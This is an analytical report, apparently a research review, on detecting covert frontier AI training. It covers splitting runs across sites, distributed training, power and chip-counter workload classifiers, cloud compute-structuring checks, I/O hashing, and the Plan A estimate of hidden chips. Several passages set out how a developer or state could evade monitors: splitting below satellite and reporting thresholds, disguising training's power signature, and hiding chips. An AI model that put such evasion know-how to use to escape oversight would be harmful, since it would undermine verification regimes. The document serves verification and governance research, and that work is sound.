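Suppose monitors have a 90% chance of finding a project at a single site. The developer divides it among ten smaller sites, and monitors have a chance p of finding each one. If the discoveries are independent, monitors miss all ten with probability (1 − p)^10, so their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

The chance that at least one of the ten sites is discovered is below 0.9 only if each site's chance, p, is below 1 − 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.21. Splitting therefore helps the developer only if it cuts each site's chance of discovery by more than three quarters. The table gives the break-even chance for other numbers of sites, assuming a 90-day run of 10^27 operations, which needs 420 MW on H100s. It leaves out the compute penalty.

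| Sites | Power at each | Splitting helps only if each site's chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 MW | – |
| 2 | 210 MW | 0.68 |
| 5 | 84 MW | 0.37 |
| 10 | 42 MW | 0.21 |
| 50 | 8 MW | 0.045 |

Whether a real project would meet this threshold depends on how quickly the chance of discovery falls as a site gets smaller. If it falls in proportion to size, each of the ten sites has a 9% chance of being found, and monitors have a 61% chance of finding at least one, so splitting helps the developer a good deal. If it falls only with the square root of size, each site has a 28% chance, and monitors have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, so splitting hurts the developer.

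Nobody has measured how the chance of detection changes with a site's size, but the limits of satellite searches suggest it drops fairly sharply somewhere around 100 MW. Splitting a project across sites therefore helps most when the project would otherwise be conspicuous. A 420 MW project split across ten sites would be below that level at every site, even with the 1.6-fold compute penalty, which would bring each to about 66 MW. A 42 MW project is already below it in one building, so splitting would hardly help it avoid satellite detection.

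Monitors also learn less from finding a site when a project is split. A 42 MW site might belong to a bank or a web company, and finding one of ten leaves nine still running. But with DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, which an inspector who gets inside could find. Some other methods divide the model between machines. The company Pluralis, for example, has trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different layers on different machines.

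### Why the ten chances are not independent

The formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the developer's risk of being detected if the sites succeed or fail together. Suppose all ten use the same cover story, which has an even chance of fooling everyone. Monitors find nothing if it works, and have a 41% chance of finding each site if it fails. The average chance per site is still 21%, but the probability of finding at least one falls from 90% to about 50%. The same problem arises when the sites are all in one closed country, because its government can keep inspectors away from all of them.

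The formula understates the risk if something connects the sites. Ten sites may share a buyer, a builder or a manager, any of which could expose the whole project at once. Reusing a building design also makes it easier to recognise one site from another, as Epoch AI did with Amazon's sites. If these connections alone have a 30% chance of exposing the project, the chance of discovery in the example rises from 61% to 73%. They would need about a 74% chance of exposing it to bring the total back to 90%. That would cancel the advantage of using many sites, if the chance of discovery does fall in proportion to size.

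Once monitors find one site, they are more likely to find the others, since its contracts, staff and network connections can lead monitors to them. The formula leaves this out because it covers only the first discovery.

### Extra traffic, staff and leases

Every additional site needs a building, a power supply, cooling and people to replace failed parts. If the developer rents space, each site also has a landlord who wants information about the tenant. Five technicians at each of ten sites would double the hypothetical covert project from 50 people to 100. At the Manhattan Project's leak rate, that would raise the expected leaks from about 0.3 to 0.6 a year. The increase could be smaller because technicians may not know what the servers are computing.

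Traffic between the sites is the one signature that a single-site project doesn't have. How much it reveals depends on the training method. Conventional training at a large scale needs new cables, which outsiders can see, while DiLoCo needs so little bandwidth that it can use existing connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over 2–5 Gbit/s. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

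The 100-billion-parameter example, with an exchange every 100 steps, averages about 1.4 Gbit/s in each direction. Roughly 280 people streaming high-definition video use that much, and compressing the data to four bits would cut the equivalent to about 80 people. Ordinary data centres move this much for backups. Regular bursts between the same few addresses might be distinctive, but the streaming version of the training method spreads the traffic out for speed, which also makes the bursts less noticeable. Encryption would hide the content from a telecoms company, but not the volume or the destinations.

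Only network operators can see the traffic between the sites, and a state running a covert project would probably control the operators inside its borders. If the sites were in several countries, foreign operators could see some of the traffic too. Existing training runs over the internet are far more exposed than a covert project would be. Participants in Covenant-72B registered on a public blockchain and stored their updates with the American company Cloudflare, where every other participant could download them.

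Reinforcement learning needs even less contact between sites. A site that generates attempts for the model to learn from occasionally receives an updated copy of the model and sends back text. From outside, it looks like a site that serves customers, so its traffic would be a weak sign of reinforcement learning.

### Tracking sites or tracking chips

Clark thinks distributed training breaks the common assumption in AI policy that governments can control development by watching large data centres. He imagines many models being trained on scattered computers "below the waterline of the monitoring systems". Epoch AI makes a narrower and better supported claim that regulators who rely on training happening in large data centres can't reach models small enough to train over the internet. That size limit is still low, because the largest internet training run used a few hundred times less compute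 than 10^26 operations. That run was also public throughout. But the limit will rise, and the capability of models below it will rise faster.

The other view is that monitors should follow the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives distributed training as one reason, because it lets many data centres train one model together. Splitting a run increases the number of chips it needs because of the compute penalty. If a 10^26 run split ten ways needs 50,000 H100s instead of 32,000, the developer has to buy another 18,000 for about $450 million. So a developer that splits a run to hide from satellites becomes somewhat easier to catch through its purchases.

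Chip accounting would still become harder, because monitors could no longer ignore small owners. *Mechanisms* gives a 5,000-chip cluster as an example of one that might join a banned run, and suggests that monitors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. Ten such clusters would be enough for the 10^26 run, even with the penalty. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed only one eight-chip server.

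Distributed training also makes untracked chips more useful. If monitors lost track of 1% of the world's stock, about 200,000 H100e, a developer would previously have had to gather those chips in a few buildings to train a large model. Assuming Epoch AI's sixfold slowdown, the same chips scattered across 10,000 sites could in theory complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 12 weeks, compared with two weeks in one place. This assumes that one project controlled all the chips, which is unlikely, and that a method tried with 20 participants would work with 10,000.

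Monitors could also limit how fast data leaves each group of chips. *Mechanisms* describes groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow external one, which could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for gradients. At 10 megabits per second, a four-bit exchange for the 100-billion-parameter model would take 11 hours, which rules out exchanging every 17 minutes. Covenant-72B's compression would cut the upload to about 37 minutes. A limit that was safe against 2024 methods might therefore need tightening every few years. Inspectors would also need physical access to install and check the limit, so it could only restrict clusters they already knew about.

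## Telling training from other work inside a known data centre

A monitor who has found a cluster and counted its chips still does not know whether they are training a model. Workload classification means working that out from physical measurements, such as how much power the chips use or how much data they exchange. Researchers reported high detection rates for several methods in 2026, but mostly tested them on one chip at a time.

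### Why training has a pulse

Chips that train a model together calculate gradients at nearly full power, then exchange them, using less power while they wait for data. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements that put the cycle at about one second and the drop in power at about 30%.

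The 32,000 H100s in the 90-day run of 10^26 operations are rated at 700 watts each. If their power draw all dropped by 30% at once, the site's load would fall by nearly 7 MW and recover about a second later, repeatedly throughout the run.

Serving users looks different from training because requests arrive at random and join or leave a server's workload at every step. Reading a prompt takes a lot of calculation, while generating the answer depends more on memory speed and uses less power. Separate servers also don't wait for one another, so their fluctuations partly cancel out. The total swing grows in proportion to the number of servers when they are synchronised, but only in proportion to its square root when they are independent. If the same chips were in 4,000 independent servers, each fluctuating as much as a training server does, their total power would typically vary by about 0.1 MW,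 roughly a sixtieth of the training swing.

Training also shows in network traffic, because chips working on the same training job constantly exchange gradients. It shows too in the counters on every Nvidia chip that record the chip's power, temperature and memory use.

### What the pulse does to the grid

The largest swings in power use come when a whole run pauses or resumes, for example to save a copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* quotes Meta's report that its data centre's power use changed instantly by tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3.1. The 16,384 chips in that run would have drawn about 21 MW, so a change that large means nearly all of them stopped or started together.

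Generators speed up or slow down slightly when supply and demand don't match, so grid operators dislike sudden changes in demand. Changes that repeat at regular intervals can be worse, because the generators in a large grid naturally sway against one another at roughly 0.1 to 2 cycles a second, and a load that pulses at a matching rate can amplify the swaying. The power drawn by training typically pulses 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, which is within that range. Kimpson and colleagues adapted their model of training power from one that other researchers had built to study grid stability.

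Grid companies therefore have their own reasons to install fast meters at large data centres. Most American commercial meters are too slow, recording usage every 15 minutes or every hour. But the same companies want operators to smooth the load, and smoothing equipment could hide the pulse from a meter on the grid side. A monitor would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips. Without smoothing, the signal may be detectable some distance from the chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reports distinguishing training from serving on the grid side of a customer's meter.

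### Measuring a chip's supply current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier fitted to labelled recordings could distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from those recordings. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, which occurs because memory speed limits that step.

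A classifier like this needs examples of prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 24 November 2026) tests the opposite approach. The operator declares what a chip will run, inspectors record what that work looks like, and the monitor flags anything that looks different.

Kimpson used the same type of chip and probe, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson trained a statistical model on recordings of this work alone, and used separate recordings to set the alarm threshold. The monitor scored five seconds of current at a time and sounded an alarm when three of five successive scores were above the threshold.

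The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a separate test, Kimpson placed 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary serving. The monitor caught every one, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes of serving, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to six an hour during serving.

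At a site with 32,000 chips, even one false alarm per chip every eight hours would mean about 4,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson did not test several chips together.

The results also depend heavily on the recordings of declared work. When the recordings left out idle time completely, the alarm sounded during 99.97% of idle time, which any inspector would notice. A subtler and worse mistake was to leave idle time out of the recordings used to fit the model but include it in those used to set the threshold. The threshold then rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. Inspectors can catch this by running some training themselves, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training and the working one flagged all of it.

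Recordings from a single day were not enough either, because a monitor based on them flagged 29% of the serving on other days. Inspectors would have to witness several sessions on the operator's own hardware and fit probes that the operator can't touch. Even then, an alarm would show only that the chip was doing undeclared work, because non-AI programs also set it off almost continuously.

### Reading the chip's own counters

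In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings that data centres can already collect, sampling nine counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200. The 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours and included image models, language models as large as DeepSeek-V3, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

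Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled 30-second stretches of activity with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At that rate, a chip that served users all day would trigger about 90 false flags, so a monitor would have to look for patterns that persist. The method carried over well to unfamiliar hardware, with accuracy still above 99% on a chip model left out of the classifier's examples.

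Counters are cheap, and a cloud company can read them on chips it rents out. But an operator who owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings. The study assumes that chips will have tamper-resistant counters and sign their readings, but current chips lack this protection.

### One meter for a whole building

A probe on every chip would be a large installation, so Kimpson and colleagues studied what a single power meter on the site's supply could detect. Because they had no recordings from a real facility, they simulated the power use, with one main job taking 90% of the AI load and eight smaller training jobs sharing the rest.

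The pulse of a real training run drifts in frequency as chips overheat or network links slow down. A test that looked for a steady frequency caught 98% of runs without drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from submarine detection that follows a slowly changing tone. This method caught at least 96% of training in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

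The table compares the three monitoring methods. It also gives the detection rate for the hardest cases each study tried, because an operator can try to disguise training as permitted work.

| | Kimpson | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Supply current of a chip | Nine chip counters | Power of the whole site |
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | None, simulated data |
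| Ordinary training detected | At least 99.9% | 98.9% | At least 96% |
| False alarm rate | 0.6% of serving, 0.1% of idle time | 3.06% of other work | 1% |
| Hardest disguised training detected | At least 99.9% | 43–87% | 87% of runs after a day |
| Access needed | Probe on each chip, witnessed recordings | Counters the operator cannot alter | Meter the operator cannot alter |

The high figure for disguised runs in Kimpson's study is less impressive because the disguises were not designed to defeat that monitor. Rahman and Tajdari's test was much harder because they let the evader study an earlier version of their classifier.

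Disguise also reduced training speed by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements. The most successful disguise in the simulated facility needed 93% more compute to train a small model equally well, which would roughly double the number of chips a covert project had to buy. Some disguised runs would still escape detection, and a harmless job with a regular cycle, such as bulk testing of a model, could set off the meter.

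A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100s showing that power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to at least 41% of a chip's declared capacity.

### Do larger runs stand out more?

In theory, training should become easier to recognise as chips are added, because synchronised swings in power use grow faster than random ones. A single chip is the hardest case. On one A100, the training cycle changed power use by only a few watts out of about 370, because the chip had no others to wait for. Rahman and Tajdari found that training spread over several chips was also harder to disguise. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, including training disguised in ways not seen before by the classifier. But their largest test used eight chips, so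 the claim that a run on thousands is unmistakable rests on theory and simulation.

How well a site meter can detect a training run depends on the run's share of the load, which can be small at a large site. In the simulation, the tracker still found training that made up a fifth of the AI load. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need only about 3% of the chips at Stargate Abilene, well below the shares tested in the simulation. Monitors could put meters on individual buildings or rows of servers, but this would require more equipment and more access.

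The run needed to reach a given capability also shrinks as algorithms and chips improve. If about 900 H100s could reach the same capability two years later, their pulse would be around 0.2 MW instead of 7 MW. Distributed training also weakens the effect of scale, because groups of chips that train separately for long periods don't pulse together. The pulse at each group's meter depends on the size of that group, not the whole run.

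### Reinforcement learning blurs the picture

Developers often divide reinforcement learning between chips that generate attempts at problems and a smaller group that updates the model, as in INTELLECT-2. A power probe or counter would probably misclassify the generating chips as serving users.

None of the three chip experiments included reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence comes from recordings in which Gargiulo and Kulp combined small model updates with text generation on one chip. When their classifier had not been trained on similar examples, it caught 48–88% of these recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip during an update raised the rate to at least 98%. A monitor may therefore be able to identify the chips that do the updating, but these could be a small part of the project, and the monitor would learn little about the project's size from measuring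 the others.

Developers are getting more capability from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic did with its Claude Sonnet models, so monitoring that looks only for the pulsing activity typical of pretraining could miss these gains.

### Runs split to stay under a reporting limit

A developer who rents chips might divide a training run into jobs that each fall below a legal reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies look for such runs in records that they mostly keep already:

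1. Compare each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the data rate between servers. A job that exceeds any of them counts as potential training.
2. Add up each customer's potential training jobs that follow one another.
3. Add up those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data.
4. Inspect the customer if a combined total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach it within a few years.

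For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job. The speed limit would be low enough that reaching the threshold takes at least three years. That is about 10^18 operations a second, the output of some 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation.

Cloud companies would have to verify customers' identities and share records, with names replaced by codes, with one another or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist consider this manageable because they assume that fewer than ten of these companies can host the largest runs. They also argue that disguising a training job can only add activity to it, so the operations and data traffic that training requires will still show up.

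Seferis and Fist did not test their proposal on hardware or measure its error rates. False alarms could be common, because a customer who used 1,000 H100s only to serve users would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, three times the suggested limit for one job. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because missing a dangerous run would be worse. Rahman and Tajdari offer their classifier as a way to check individual jobs more precisely, which could reduce the number of inspections.

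Seferis and Fist note that their method fails on training whose parts exchange almost no data. They thought such training unlikely for the largest models, partly because the experiments they considered used only four servers. Distributed training has since improved, which makes this exception more important. The method also depends on a cloud company willing to report its customers, so it does not cover developers or governments that own their chips.

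### Recording what enters and leaves

Inspectors could check the data that chips receive and send, instead of inferring what the chips are doing from their power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes putting a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

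Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and ask for the matching data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how the operator would enter this data into a secure facility, which would rerun the declared work and tell inspectors only whether the results match. Because the operator cannot predict which records inspectors will choose, it has to keep all of them accurate.

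Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibre, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes. The device also rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message and sends packets on a fixed schedule.

This would not stop undeclared training inside the building, but it would make the resulting model hard to get out. That holds only if the monitored connections are the only way out, which requires guards and inspections. Even then, some leakage would remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They think making AI outputs exactly reproducible could prevent most of this leakage.

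They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have a software simulation that handles 39 megabits a second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000 megabits a second.

### Prototypes in late 2026

The experimental equipment exists but is still at laboratory scale. Amodo, a hardware company, hosts the H200 that both supply-current studies used. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes verification research as already under way and calls for more teams to build competing designs, which would also benefit Amodo's business. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on sensors, secure computing and ways of rerunning AI work.

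*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy. It is a LessWrong post of 1 December by a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily for research. The post argues that a treaty to pause training would, for now, probably have to shut data centres down, and that better tools would allow them to reopen. The published experiments support the conclusion that the tools are not ready. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a real cluster with an external meter, but they do not yet have the hardware to do it.

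## How large a project could a state hide?

Meters and probes can only test a cluster that somebody has already found. The fullest public estimate of how much computing a government could hide is in *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors wrote it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and delay it until 2040. The agreement would be worth little if either country could secretly build superintelligence first, so Larsen and his colleagues estimated how many chips a covert project could hide and how fast it could work.

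### What the plan declares and tracks

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of new chips. Because so few companies design and make AI chips, the governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check. Next, they locate existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and the chip companies' customer records lead to most of the others. The owners then move their chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other country's chips are doing.

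Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the initial cost at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Developers would also have to publish their algorithms, though not their trained models, so a covert project could read the algorithms too. To limit how much this helps covert projects, regulators would slow algorithmic progress and let declared projects advance mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can count and guard.

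### Where the half a million comes from

The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the discussion under the project's announcement, one author gave figures for a branch of the scenario in which China runs a covert project. That project has about 500,000 H100e, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The world uses roughly half of its total for AI research, so the covert project has 0.25% of the world's compute, or 0.5% as much as everyone else uses for research.

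A worse case is possible. If the governments missed 1.5% of 200 million H100e, 3 million would be unaccounted for, although many of those would be broken or scattered among small owners. According to one author, the team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could hide about 0.5% of world compute, or 1 million H100e. The team thinks an American project could probably hide a similar share, but has studied that case less closely.

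*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. That would be 5% of all AI chips, more than three times the share that Plan A expects to remain unlocated. Governments with access to sales records and the power to inspect should be able to trace more chips than researchers using public data, but nobody has tried it.

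| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips traced to an owner | Epoch AI's estimates from public data |
| About 1 million chips that nobody could trace | Koopmanschap and Barten's rough judgement |
| 660,000 H100e smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate from known cases and dealers |
| 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029 | Plan A's forecast |
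| 98.5% of chips located | Plan A's forecast, assuming both governments cooperate |
| 500,000 H100e in one covert project | Assumption in one branch of the scenario |
| More than a decade to overtake the deal | Output of the authors' model |

The assumed 500,000 H100e is less than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had already moved to China three years earlier. Many separate companies own those chips, but the Chinese government could requisition them and may know where some of them are. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) reports that China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, has been helping Chinese companies obtain advanced chips and smuggle them in, and that its chief, Chen Yixin, heads the effort. So 500,000 looks low for China if smuggling continues until 2029, unless much of the smuggled stock becomes known when the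 agreement starts.

The forecast of 200 million H100e looks cautious. It implies that the stock grows about 2.2-fold a year from roughly 20 million at the end of 2025, while chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 310 million H100e, and the same covert project would have 0.16% of them. As declared compute grows, a covert project of the same size matters less in a race, but inspectors have to account for a larger percentage of all chips to rule it out.

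### Power, buildings and secret factories

At Stargate Abilene's efficiency, 500,000 H100e would need about 400 MW for the computing equipment alone, or about 1 GW at the efficiency of the Chinese chips at Horinger. Either load would be conspicuous at a single site, so a covert developer would have a strong reason to spread the chips across many sites. With the American chips, each of fifty sites with 10,000 H100e would draw 8 MW.

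Koopmanschap and Barten examine how recognisable sites of this size are. They focus on cooling because it is the main external difference between a data centre and other buildings.

| Size of site | Power | Usual cooling | How common the equipment is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
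| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of American commercial buildings, covering 19% of floor space, have central chillers |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning |

A 10,000 H100e site needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly detect unhidden sites down to this size, and that detection becomes much harder below it. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A cluster in that range could complete a run of 10^26 operations in one to ten months.

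The 10 MW limit rests on one study by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a country. Epoch AI has to search for them, which is why it already has trouble below 100 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better than either, but they don't publish their results.

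Hiding the electricity use also seems possible for a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. At 1.3 kW per chip, 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for distributed training, though not easily.

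Training one model across 50 sites might take about twice as many operations as training it at one. But much AI research consists of separate experiments, which can run at separate sites with no penalty.

A state could also try to make chips in secret, but this looks much harder than hiding them. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert factories cannot produce leading AI chips today and probably won't be able to for some years. If less advanced chips became good enough, a secret factory would be more practical, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

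Reporters learned of China's effort to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machine years before the project could supply anyone. According to a Reuters report cited by a commenter on Plan A, former ASML engineers completed a prototype in 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028.

### Counting chips or searching for buildings

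Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. They think distributed training makes clusters of about 5,000 chips a concern, and expect that a state with the chips could hide each cluster. They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote, more than 80% of data-centre power use had nothing to do with AI, so inspecting every large building would mean visiting many irrelevant ones, including some that run secret government networks. There are also far fewer factories making AI chips (under 20) than data centres.

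They still recommend monitoring data centre construction as well. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on both. Its drafters expect governments to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, and consider sites above 100,000 H100e hard to hide. They see a significant challenge in giving each side justified confidence that the other is not running a secret project on undeclared chips.

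Tracking new chips cannot solve that problem, because it misses chips that disappeared before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that if monitors controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement started. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Chips the search missed would remain hidden unless someone found the site or talked. Scher and Thiergart therefore wanted governments to start early, for example by closely following the resale of H100s throughout 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 480,000 H100e to China that year.

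The commentator Dave Friedman objects that tracking nearly all of the world's compute is not politically feasible. Plan A doesn't really answer this, because its scenario, as Alexander describes it, has America making only good choices while other countries behave as they normally would. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis, and accept that these could prevent enforcement before any technical limit does. The current evidence favours Friedman, since even the chip-location rules that Congress is considering exempt chips inside the United States. A crisis could change that quickly, and Plan A relies on this happening.

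### Why the authors expect a decade

A project with 500,000 H100e could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in six days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. Even so, according to the paper's calculations, such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

One commenter on the announcement could not see why the covert project would be so slow. In the scenario, the pause begins in early 2030, and without it developers would have reached superintelligence in 2031. The covert branch seemed to imply AI at the level of the best human experts in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044, so the hidden project would take over ten years to do about one year's work, even though it could read everyone else's research.

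An author replied that compute drives research, and the covert project has far less of it. The model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, reproduces the effect. With 0.5% of the world's research compute and as much labour as everyone else, the project would work at 9% of normal speed and take 11 years to do a year's work. The paper's own model is more detailed, so the agreement is partly luck, but the simple version is still useful for seeing how much each assumption matters.

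| Assumption | Time to do one year's work |
|---|---|
| 500,000 hidden H100e | 11 years |
| 1 million hidden H100e | 8 years |
| 3 million hidden H100e | 5 years |
| 500,000 H100e and a tenth of the labour | About 40 years |
| 500,000 H100e and methods that make each chip 100 times as productive | 1.4 years |

Six times as many hidden chips would cut the time by a little more than half. The labour assumption matters more, and it is generous to give the project as much labour as everyone else, because AI agents also need chips to run on. But the table compares the project with the whole world's research. Compared with one leading company that had a fifth of the world's research compute, the project would need only about five years.

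How much a hidden project's size matters also depends on what everyone else is doing. One of the authors argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the declared projects would keep improving. Under a complete shutdown of AI development, the same cluster might make one or two tenfold gains in algorithmic efficiency during the 2030s and come within a few years of fully automating AI research. However, Plan A requires a very large stock of declared chips. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* acknowledges Tom Davidson's criticism that companies could quickly redirect those chips to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

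### How long the secret could last

A slow project has to stay hidden for longer. If outsiders had a 5% chance of exposing it each year, the chance of exposure over the 14 years from 2030 to 2044 would be 51%. It would be 77% at 10% a year and 96% at 20%. Nobody has measured the annual chance for a project like this. Iran's centrifuge programme stayed secret for 15 years, but Natanz and Fordow both came to light within about three years of the start of construction.

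Staff would add to the risk. If 500 people knew the project's purpose, and leaked and spied at the Manhattan Project's rates, there would be about 44 leaks and three cases of espionage in 14 years. The project would also run short of chips. A commenter pointed out that AI chips mostly fail after about five years and would be hard to replace under an agreement that tracked every new one. If half failed every five years, only about 70,000 of 500,000 chips would still work by 2044. Running the chips less hard might make them last longer, but would slow the research further.

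The same commenter, who favoured dismantling the chip industry instead, put the chance that spies would expose a covert project above 70%, which would correspond to about 8% a year over 14 years. The commenter expected other countries to bomb the project once they found it, and thought that neither government would take the risk, especially if both were truly afraid of AI. Another participant replied that fear would only lead the two governments to agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain power by secretly exceeding it. The first answered that countries sometimes keep promises even when breaking them would benefit them. In nuclear history, some countries have kept such promises and others have broken them.

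The authors think that by 2040 in the scenario, better verification equipment and lie detectors, which don't exist yet, would make them very confident that no such project existed. Without that technology they are less sure, but they still think outsiders would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e. Elsewhere in the discussion, an author gave reliable lie detectors only about a two-thirds chance of arriving in such a scenario, and said that the plan did not depend on them. Without lie detectors, the case for detection depends more heavily on ordinary espionage.

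One author puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. A co-author gives the agreement a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within its first ten years. These are personal judgements, and the authors say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

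### An algorithm that needs fewer chips

The answer depends most on how much compute dangerous AI will need. In the table above, a hundredfold improvement in methods shortens the work from 11 years to less than a year and a half, far more than any plausible increase in hidden chips would. If algorithms kept improving at the recent central estimate of sixfold a year, a hundredfold gain would take about two and a half years. If regulators slowed the rate to 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than 11 years. These rates describe the compute needed to train a model of fixed capability. Research may not speed up by as much, but faster algorithmic progress would still shorten the work.

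Several commenters thought this was the plan's weakest point. One feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict publication, as the United States did with military radar. Another asked how that would help if both governments had the algorithm, since each could then run it without the other knowing. The first conceded that this would still be very bad, and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay they would cause.

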